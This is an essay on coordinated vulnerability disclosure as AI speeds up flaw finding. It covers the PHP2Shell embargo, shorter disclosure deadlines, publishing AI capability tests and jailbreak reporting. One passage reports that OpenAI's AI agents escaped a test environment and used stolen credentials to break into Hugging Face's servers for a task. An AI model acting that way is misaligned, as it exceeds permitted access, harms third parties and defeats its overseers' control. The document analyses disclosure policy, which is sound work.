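PHP is the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. In 2026 its maintainers had to coordinate fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer fixing a problem from an external audit noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody could show how to exploit this at the time. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The team decided by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay that the Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls "a structural failure".

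On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. Everyone at the Foundation who worked on security made fixing the flaw their top priority, eventually working through weekends. The plan was to give the patches under embargo to large hosting companies and to distributors, which package PHP for their own customers, so that they could have fixed versions ready for the public release.

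The embargo held until 20 October, two days before the planned release. That afternoon the flaws' CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, began to circulate online. PHP announced that a security release was coming and brought the release forward by a day, while distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif posted a video of its proof of concept by mistake (Moussouris, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). At 07:41 UTC the next morning, the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the patch under the embargo, published versions of PHP containing the fix, more than six hours before the release.

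*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that several security companies in the group had by then confirmed seeing exploits in use, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the reports described people probing for the flaw, with no confirmed success, and that Chainguard had acted without telling the PHP team. Close to 100 companies were observing the embargo. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

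Some evidence supports Lorenc. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches shipped, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Krebs's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reported that the network company Cloudflare had also detected some exploitation. An attempt can fail, so this evidence is compatible with the Foundation's statement that it had identified no functional exploit at the time of release. But it suggests that somebody outside the group knew about the flaws before the CVE numbers leaked.

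The outsider may have found the flaw without a leak. Lorenc said that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same issue, using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris writes. She helped organise an earlier disclosure on this scale in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly while people installed patches that gave away little about the flaw, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days later. Moussouris thinks the research community has become too large for such a request to work, and each additional finder makes a leak more likely.

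Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, nevertheless concludes that the embargo largely held and that coordination worked, because no wave of mass break-ins followed in the first days. Whittaker partly credits luck, since the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the project had to correct one of the October fixes in November. Another critical flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing a patch for it four weeks later, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

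### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI drew a general procedure from the PHP case and published it on the day of the release. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the company led a coalition of researchers and security providers for two months, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes. The plan is for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

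1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also direct frontier models at the patch to look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write rules that block attack traffic.
3. The group informs governments. In the PHP case this included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
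4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
5. After the patch is public, the group issues guidance and keeps helping people install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw early by considering whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which could be a few traces of an attack to look for or a working exploit. The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers started using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it or if stalled work put users at more risk.

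The plan would have given the PHP group a clearer procedure, but it doesn't remove the difficulty the group faced. The second and fourth stages add people who might leak, and OpenAI is still asking maintainers and operators how to weigh early notice against that risk and how long disclosure windows should be. The third stage requires some trust in governments, because they protect networks but also keep flaws secret to use for espionage.

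### Is secrecy still worth the effort?

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, argues that coordination matters more now that AI finds flaws so quickly. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, maintains that speed cannot override the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. Once a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge how serious it is in practice, write a reliable fix and explain to operators what to do. People in different organisations share such work before it is finished only if they trust each other. Red Hat has an interest in this process because, as it points out, it is the only private company that acts as a last-resort authority in disputes over CVE numbers. But PHP's experience supports the claim that the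 process still depends on human work. From July to October, its security team published 15 CVEs and also had to check over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team couldn't reproduce.

Trust breaks down easily. In November another company published a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, blames security companies' competition for attention and suggests that people will remember who can't keep an agreement. Such a company is presumably punished by hearing about the next flaw later than its competitors.

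Other experienced maintainers think secrecy has lost much of its value. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, told new colleagues for years that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment because the finder offered rare insight and kept it confidential. He withdraws that advice in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), arguing that anyone can now ask a language model to look for flaws, so attackers don't have to wait for a public report, and the difficult part is working out which of the model's findings are real. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so open-source projects need to release fixes faster.

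The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have already acted on something like this view. They now ask people to file reports of low and medium severity in their public issue tracker, where attackers can read them too, but still take the most serious reports in private. They are requesting a form of full disclosure, which researchers once used to put pressure on software makers. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) recommends curl's policy to other projects because many are overwhelmed with reports.

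Red Hat and Valsorda agree that checking and repairing flaws is now the slow part. They disagree on whether an embargo can still allow enough time for that work. The answer may well be different for a flaw like PHP's, which took a long, difficult chain of steps to exploit, than for one that any model finds on the first try.

### The November 2026 deadlines

Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced Project Zero's new policy on 13 November. The team now publishes a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and that number will fall in two steps. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the 90-day window the company had applied to Mythos Preview's findings in April. The new periods apply to flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

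| Policy | In force from | Deadline, counted from the report | If a fix comes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, "90+30" | 2021 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, "Full 90" | 13 November 2026 | 90 days | No change |
| Project Zero, "Full 60" | 2 February 2027 | 60 days | No change |
| Project Zero, "Full 30" | 3 January 2028 | 30 days | No change |
| Anthropic, old policy | Before 2027 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch |
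| Anthropic, new policy | 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Full details 30 days after the patch |

Both organisations give faster rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic writes that its old window was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, but that when one model can find a flaw, someone running another model is now increasingly likely to find it too. It adds that models can help write fixes. Silvanovich gives two further reasons. Attackers with language models can study a patch and work out the flaw almost immediately, so the 30 days after a fix no longer protect users and may give them a false sense of safety. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

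The first step, Full 90, gives vendors that fix flaws quickly more time before the details are published. Under the old rule, if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 10, the details were published on day 40. Under Full 90, they are published on day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Slow vendors lose time, because a fix on day 85 used to delay publication until day 115 and now delays it only until day 90. A computer can apply the new rule, and Project Zero no longer has to agree with the vendor on whether a flaw counts as fixed.

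Anthropic still waits to publish after a patch is released, which Project Zero considers pointless. Unlike Project Zero, it also allows more time for less serious flaws. Silvanovich rejects basing deadlines on severity because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw.

Project Zero and Anthropic both allow exceptions to their deadlines. Project Zero handles flaws already under attack under a separate Google policy, may publish early if others have made the details public, and has occasionally given more time for hardware problems such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic keeps a seven-day window for flaws under attack. It will agree on a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Its new deadlines also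 don't cover findings that no human has reviewed. If a maintainer doesn't answer a report, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of the previous 30. Some serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and Anthropic gave their maintainers 30 more days.

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline at once would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still reorganising how they make patches. They also feared that their engineers would put a minor Project Zero report ahead of a more serious one from somebody else, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefits, which is why the deadline falls over more than a year. The gradual schedule answers the first and third objections well. It does much less to stop engineers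 from putting Project Zero's reports first, because those reports will still carry a deadline that many others lack.

In the PHP case, the public fix came 71 days after Calif's report, although PHP's security staff had made the problem their top priority. The flaw would have become public on 10 October under a 60-day deadline, 11 days before the patch, and in early September under a 30-day deadline. Perhaps the team would have chosen a rougher fix sooner, but some of the most important flaws will probably need the exceptions. Delay was also risky, since Amazon saw somebody trying to use the flaws before the 71 days were over.

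### What a delay requires

Every version of coordinated disclosure since RFPolicy has assumed that the finder can identify someone able to fix the flaw. PHP has a security team, but the owners of plenty of other software have gone out of business or lost interest. A coordinator can help search for a responsible person but can't do much if none exists.

A fix also has to be possible within the time allowed. PHP's developers knew about the underlying problem for two years before they settled on a solution, and a processor flaw may be impossible to remove without replacing the chip. The fix then has to reach the people who need it. Google had patches for Stagefright within days but could not install them on most of the affected phones.

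Finally, the finding has to stay private in the meantime. This used to depend mostly on the discretion of the people who knew, but it now also depends on how many others are running similar models on the same code, which the finder can't observe or control. Shorter deadlines are a reasonable response, as long as the other three conditions hold. When no fix is coming, there is nothing to wait for, and the finder has to choose between warning people about something they can't repair and keeping quiet for as long as the secret lasts.

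## The case for publishing AI capability tests openly

Advocates of open publication would usually warn people about a danger even if nobody can fix it yet. They think that people protect themselves better when they know about it, and that companies deal with it sooner when their customers know.

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued for publishing software flaws openly. He wrote that secrecy makes sense only if hackers cannot find a flaw themselves and vendors will spend money fixing flaws that nobody has heard of, and he considers both assumptions false. Most of the harm from a flaw falls on the software's users, so the vendor treats it mainly as a public relations problem, which publication makes bigger. Schneier recalls that vendors ignored private reports, dismissed flaws that researchers announced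 without details, and began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers published the full details.

### How much they want published

Few advocates ask for every layer of an AI evaluation to be published. Schneier comes closest in his essay defending the publication of complete details, but he is writing about software. He also accepts giving vendors a head start, as long as researchers can still threaten full disclosure. The blog foo.be takes a similar view from the user's side. It argues that people need information about a flaw, however it came out, to work out whether the flaw affects them, and that they can decide for themselves how far to trust that information.

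People who work on AI evaluations want developers to publish more about their methods than they do now, but far from everything. McCaslin and colleagues, some of whom work for testing organisations, ask developers to state how many questions a test had, who checked the answers, how the testers elicited the model's best performance and whether they disagreed about the result. They do not ask for the full set of questions or transcripts. They also changed or dropped criteria that biosecurity experts and people familiar with developers' testing considered too sensitive.

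Defenders of open models care most about the weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers who have a model's weights can repeat experiments on it after a company would have retired it, and can study behaviour that a closed model's filters suppress. They add that weights reveal little about the training data or how people use the model, so they also want developers to publish documentation and data.

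Supporters of the new American state laws ask for the least disclosure, mostly summaries of what developers tested and found. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

These groups disagree with advocates of withholding about whether to publish methods, test tasks and elicitation recipes. Hardly anyone in them wants to publish a working attack on unpatched software or a laboratory protocol for a pathogen.

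### The arguments for publication

The simplest argument for publishing is that a score does not teach anyone how to carry out the attack. Someone who could not break into a server before reading AISI's success rate for Mythos Preview still can't. This is a good argument for publishing headline results and most information about method, but it does not cover transcripts of successful attacks or instructions for eliciting abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

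Outsiders also need to know how testers ran a test to find mistakes in it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 report, for which the company took a published test of laboratory protocols and changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. The new version may well be more realistic, but readers can't compare the score with anyone else's unless OpenAI documents the change. Other reports give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Such mistakes can make governments too relaxed or too worried about a model.

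Developers also have some freedom to decide what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues want them to say which scores would be worrying, and whether they decided this before or after running the test. In the paper's invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The testers declare in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while a higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more tests. A developer that hasn't set a threshold in advance can see a score of 65% and then set the worrying level at 70%.

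Schneier's economic argument applies to AI developers too. If a criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. Publishing a bad test result gives customers and legislators a reason to ask what the developer is doing about it. There is much better evidence that this works for software, where vendors came to fix almost all of the flaws Project Zero reported within its deadline, than for AI, which has no comparable record. An AI developer under pressure can also do less than a software vendor, because better filters leave the dangerous ability in the model.

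The threat of publication is also weaker in AI. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can publish it without Microsoft's permission, but a tester of an unreleased model needs the developer to provide access. A tester who published against the developer's wishes would probably not get access to the next model.

Advocates also argue that attackers can test models themselves. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, Schneier (2008) discusses a court order that stopped three students from presenting flaws in Boston's subway fare cards. He argues that suppressing research makes sense only if criminals do no research of their own, nobody else finds the flaw and the results never leak. He prefers the reasoning of a Dutch court in a similar case, which blamed the damage on the company that made and sold a faulty chip, not on the researchers who wrote about it. Criminals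 can also do their own research on any public AI model by giving it an old software flaw and seeing whether it writes a working exploit. The argument doesn't cover restricted models such as Mythos Preview.

Finally, many people who need the information can't get it privately. Nearly 100 companies received advance notice of the PHP flaws, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and developers. In both cases, a school or a small hosting firm had to rely on public announcements. Published test results also give legislators better evidence for deciding when to act. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. But a school only needs to know that attacks will become more common and what to do about it, which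 it can learn from a headline result and some practical advice, without the test tasks.

### What publication adds to the risk

Kapoor and colleagues judged the harm of openness by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it equally well. They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis this test requires. Some described a threat well without checking what criminals could already do or which defences existed.

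The test's six steps also apply to a published result such as Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym score for GPT-5.5. The model wrote working exploits for about 13% of the known vulnerabilities with OpenAI's filters off, and for none with them on.

1. **Identify the threat.** Suppose a criminal with basic programming skills wants to break into servers whose owners never installed an old patch, but can't write exploit code.
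2. **Assess the existing risk.** The flaws were already in public databases, and free attack tools were available long before language models. The criminal could also have tried GPT-5.5 without reading the paper.
3. **List the existing defences.** Maintainers had released a fix for every flaw in the test. OpenAI's default filters stopped most attempts before the model had used any tools.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The criminal learns from the score that the model is capable of the work and that the filters are the main obstacle. This could encourage an attempt to get past them, but the score doesn't help with how. Nobody has shown that a criminal acted on the result.
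5. **Consider new defences.** OpenAI can strengthen the filters for all users at once. Server owners have one more reason to install old patches, although those who have ignored them for years may not read papers about AI.
6. **State the assumptions.** This analysis assumes that the filters hold up against a determined user and that no unfiltered model is equally good. If either assumption fails, the model becomes more dangerous, but the score adds even less, because criminals can then see for themselves what the model does.

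Publishing this score therefore seems to add little risk. Publishing the transcripts of the successful runs would add more, because the criminal could immediately use the exploits in them on unpatched servers. Step 3 would look much worse if the test were about biological weapons, because there is usually no equivalent of a software patch.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined a related case, automated searches for software flaws, and concluded that open models added little to the risk. They knew of no evidence that criminals were successfully using open models for this. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since improved so much that the conclusion is out of date, but they did state the assumptions it depended on. Anthropic's decision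 to give Mythos Preview to defenders first can be seen as an attempt to keep the first assumption true.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed. It also can't deal with unforeseen risks. This is a serious limitation for capability tests, which sometimes reveal unexpected abilities.

### Who controls publication

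Developers run many of the tests on their own models, decide how much effort to put into them and choose what to publish. A bad result could delay a profitable release, so they have a reason to withhold it. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases show that a company that controls the evidence about its own product can hide or distort it, though they don't show that AI companies do so.

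AI companies may also gain from publishing an alarming result. "Our model can break into almost anything" is a warning, but customers and investors can also read it as a sign that the model is extremely capable. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) points to an essay about an early case of publicity without much evidence. At a security conference in Las Vegas, two researchers showed a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop in under a minute. They had used another company's wireless hardware and did not release the details, so the audience could not check what the video proved about Apple's own product. The video still got more press attention than anything else at the conference.

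A headline result without a method has the same weakness, because readers can't tell whether it is a serious warning or an advertisement. Anthropic did better in April, since outsiders can examine the flaws it described in full and will eventually be able to check its hashes. The risks of exaggeration and concealment are both reasons to publish the method along with the headline.

Independent testers can correct for these incentives, but only if the developer's staff can talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether they can. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dispute followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information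 for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not specify the information or the policies.

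The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited how Korbak communicated with METR, without further details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

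Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't tell whether the material was evidence that advocates of openness want published or something any company would protect. Either way, employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator. This is a problem even for people who oppose full publication, because many of them want developers to show sensitive details to a trusted third party.

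### What the law requires

Laws and official codes now limit developers' freedom to decide what to publish, but not by much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, which are documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce serious risks. Three sets of rules matter most for test results:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers publish | What they may leave out |
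|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar documents to California's | Probably much the same as in California |
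| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, available since July 2025 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Among other things, these companies must say how far outside evaluators were involved. If a company redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company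 made them reasonably and in good faith. On a plain reading, this could cover exaggerating a danger as well as hiding it.

SB 53 gives advocates of openness less than they want. A summary of results doesn't have to include the details of method that McCaslin and colleagues ask for, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists disclosure of testing among the requirements left out of this narrower law. Companies can publish the summary on the day they release the model, which is too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release it. If a company uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

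The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It includes expert-level help with making a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. A test of how well a model helps a human hacker may therefore fall outside the duty to publish. The definition also excludes information already available in similar form from other sources, which essentially writes Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test into law.

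SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law probably wouldn't cover communications like the ones in dispute at OpenAI.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law, with a few important differences. One is that the act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use that power to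 demand more detailed reports without a new law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce systemic risks. One way to show compliance is to follow the Code of Practice. Developers that sign the code send their full reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, while the public gets at most a summary. The regulator can therefore check the testing method even if outside researchers can't.

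Some states are also starting to require independent checks. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires yearly compliance audits by an outside firm, according to the accounting firm KPMG. California has so far only set up a voluntary auditing scheme, but in September the governor asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make independent verification compulsory (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

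### A guide for attackers?

Suppose testers publish a table showing that one public model writes working exploits far more often than seven others. A criminal who might have spent weeks on the wrong model can go straight to the best one, and knows which kinds of attack to try first. The criminal can get instructions from the model, so the table is useful even though it contains none.

Advocates of openness can answer that the criminal would have found out soon anyway, since developers advertise how well their models write code and trying several of them costs little. Defenders can use the same table to choose a model for checking their own software, and the developer of the top-scoring model learns that its filters need attention. If a detail would mostly help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues would let testers redact it and have an independent body verify the redacted text. Others have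 developed this idea into several tiers of reporting.

This answer is fairly convincing for hacking tests on public models, because a criminal can run an exploit and see at once whether it works. It is much less convincing for biology. People without training can't easily tell good laboratory advice from bad, so a ranking by trusted experts would give them information they couldn't get by trying the models. The answer is also weaker for open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi, whose developers can't tighten the filters on copies that people already have.

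## The case for telling defenders first

When a developer announces a dangerous AI capability publicly, hospitals learn about it at the same time as criminals. Advocates of coordinated disclosure would tell the hospitals first, or at least the agencies and companies that protect them. A researcher who finds a software flaw would normally start with the vendor, but it is often unclear who could act on a warning about an AI capability, so much of the advocates' work has gone into deciding whom to tell.

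### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A detailed plan called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC) appeared in June 2024, based partly on interviews with 66 experts. "Dual-use" capabilities here are those that can cause serious harm but may also help defenders. Examples include automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or making it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon.

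The plan has three roles: finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders discover the capability and report it to the coordinator. Most would be the developer's own testers, but a finder could also be an outside evaluator such as METR, a government institute or an independent researcher. The coordinator is an office that sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI developers, cloud providers and companies that make DNA to order. For each kind of risk, an agency with the right expertise would lead a standing group of defenders, so that the coordinator could alert them all at once.

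CDDC's preferred coordinator is a US government office set up by Congress. It would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The plan also calls for a shared scale of urgency, modelled on CISA's scale for software flaws, which runs from "track" to "act". A well-known point of contact would be useful in itself, because researchers who don't know whom to tell may post their findings online.

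Early notice helps only if attackers don't yet know about the capability, or know about it but can't get a model that has it. CDDC therefore limits who is told and aims to give defenders "maximal time" before the public hears. Under Project Zero's policy, by contrast, everyone knows the publication date from the start. Without such a date, an agency that repeatedly needs more time could keep a finding private indefinitely, much as software vendors did in the early 1990s.

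### What defenders would do with the notice

In the first of CDDC's two invented scenarios, a developer notices partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security to prevent the model's theft. The agencies responsible for sectors such as energy spend the following months using the model to search for flaws in those sectors' systems and get them patched. A year later an adversary has an equally capable model, but attacks with it achieve little.

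This good outcome depends on defenders having that year and on operators installing the patches. The PHP and Stagefright cases suggest that neither is guaranteed. But the scenario shows why advance notice is valuable in cybersecurity. Defenders can use the dangerous capability themselves, and each flaw they fix stays fixed no matter who builds the next model.

In the second scenario, academic researchers test a new version of an open-source biological design tool before its release and discover that it has become much better at designing viruses. Some designs might also get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Forecasts suggest that many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The researchers tell the developer, which has to inform the coordinator. If it doesn't, the researchers can do so through a whistleblowing channel. The Department of Defense or the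 health department then leads the response, starting by confirming the finding in a government laboratory.

Defenders have nothing to patch in this case, but they could ask the developer to restrict the tool to researchers at known institutions who have a reasonable purpose. DNA suppliers could develop checks that don't rely only on resemblance to known pathogens, and could require a signed certificate with each design that records what the user asked the tool to do. Government scientists could try using the tool to develop vaccines faster.

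Some of this would probably take longer than the 6 to 12 months available, and none of it removes the capability. Restricting access works only if the developer gives up its plan to release the tool openly. Still, a DNA supplier that starts improving its checks half a year before release is better prepared than one that starts on the day.

### The American institutions since 2024

CDDC built on President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most capable models to report certain test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. CDDC had already warned that the order's reporting rules had an uncertain legal basis and asked Congress to replace them with a law. The US AI Safety Institute, which CDDC asked Congress to fund and considered as a possible home for the coordinator, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation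 in June 2025.

In 2024, CDDC complained that employees of AI companies had no whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 now protects some of them. Companies also still report to the federal government. On 2 December 2026, three federal bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the three were CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones. So the government does get early notice, but apparently through agencies that have other jobs rather than through the dedicated office CDDC had in mind.

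### Reporting flaws in a model

A model can also have flaws that aren't dangerous capabilities, such as a filter that fails or a tendency to give bad mental-health advice. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee explored how the lessons of software disclosure might apply to this kind of unintended behaviour. In 2025, Longpre and Appel summarised a fuller proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They found that many researchers never report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when other developers' models have the same flaw.

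The proposal starts with a standard report in which the researcher states which system has the flaw, when it appeared, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it breaks. A model may answer the same question differently, so the researcher should also state how often the bad output appears. A developer would respond very differently to a harmful answer that appears once in ten attempts than to one that appears once in a million.

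The second part is a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. Many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Read broadly, these terms cover a lot of ordinary safety testing, and a university researcher may not want to risk a lawsuit over how they should be interpreted.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, which could include several developers, the services that host their models, the makers of apps built on them and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. Telling everyone affected matters more for AI than for most software because similar models often share flaws. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes once that company has a fix, attackers can try the same attack on its competitors.

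Anthropic supports part of this idea. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for developers to tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, and mentions a pilot with other AI companies. This would spread warnings faster, but it wouldn't give outside researchers anywhere to send their reports.

### Who can report a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. Because the developer of a closed model can fix its filters, jailbreaks should suit coordinated disclosure better than most AI findings. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe way to report them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers.

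They found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To use it, researchers had to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed, unless the company expressly agreed to disclosure. OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A software embargo normally ends with a fix or a deadline, but these agreements have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, a practice Longpre and Appel wanted to make routine.

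The companies grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that outsiders cannot see. They advertise that their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (xAI at the time) about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, since a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave such reports unanswered.

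Google says it prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method. They also dispute that fixes must be slow, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

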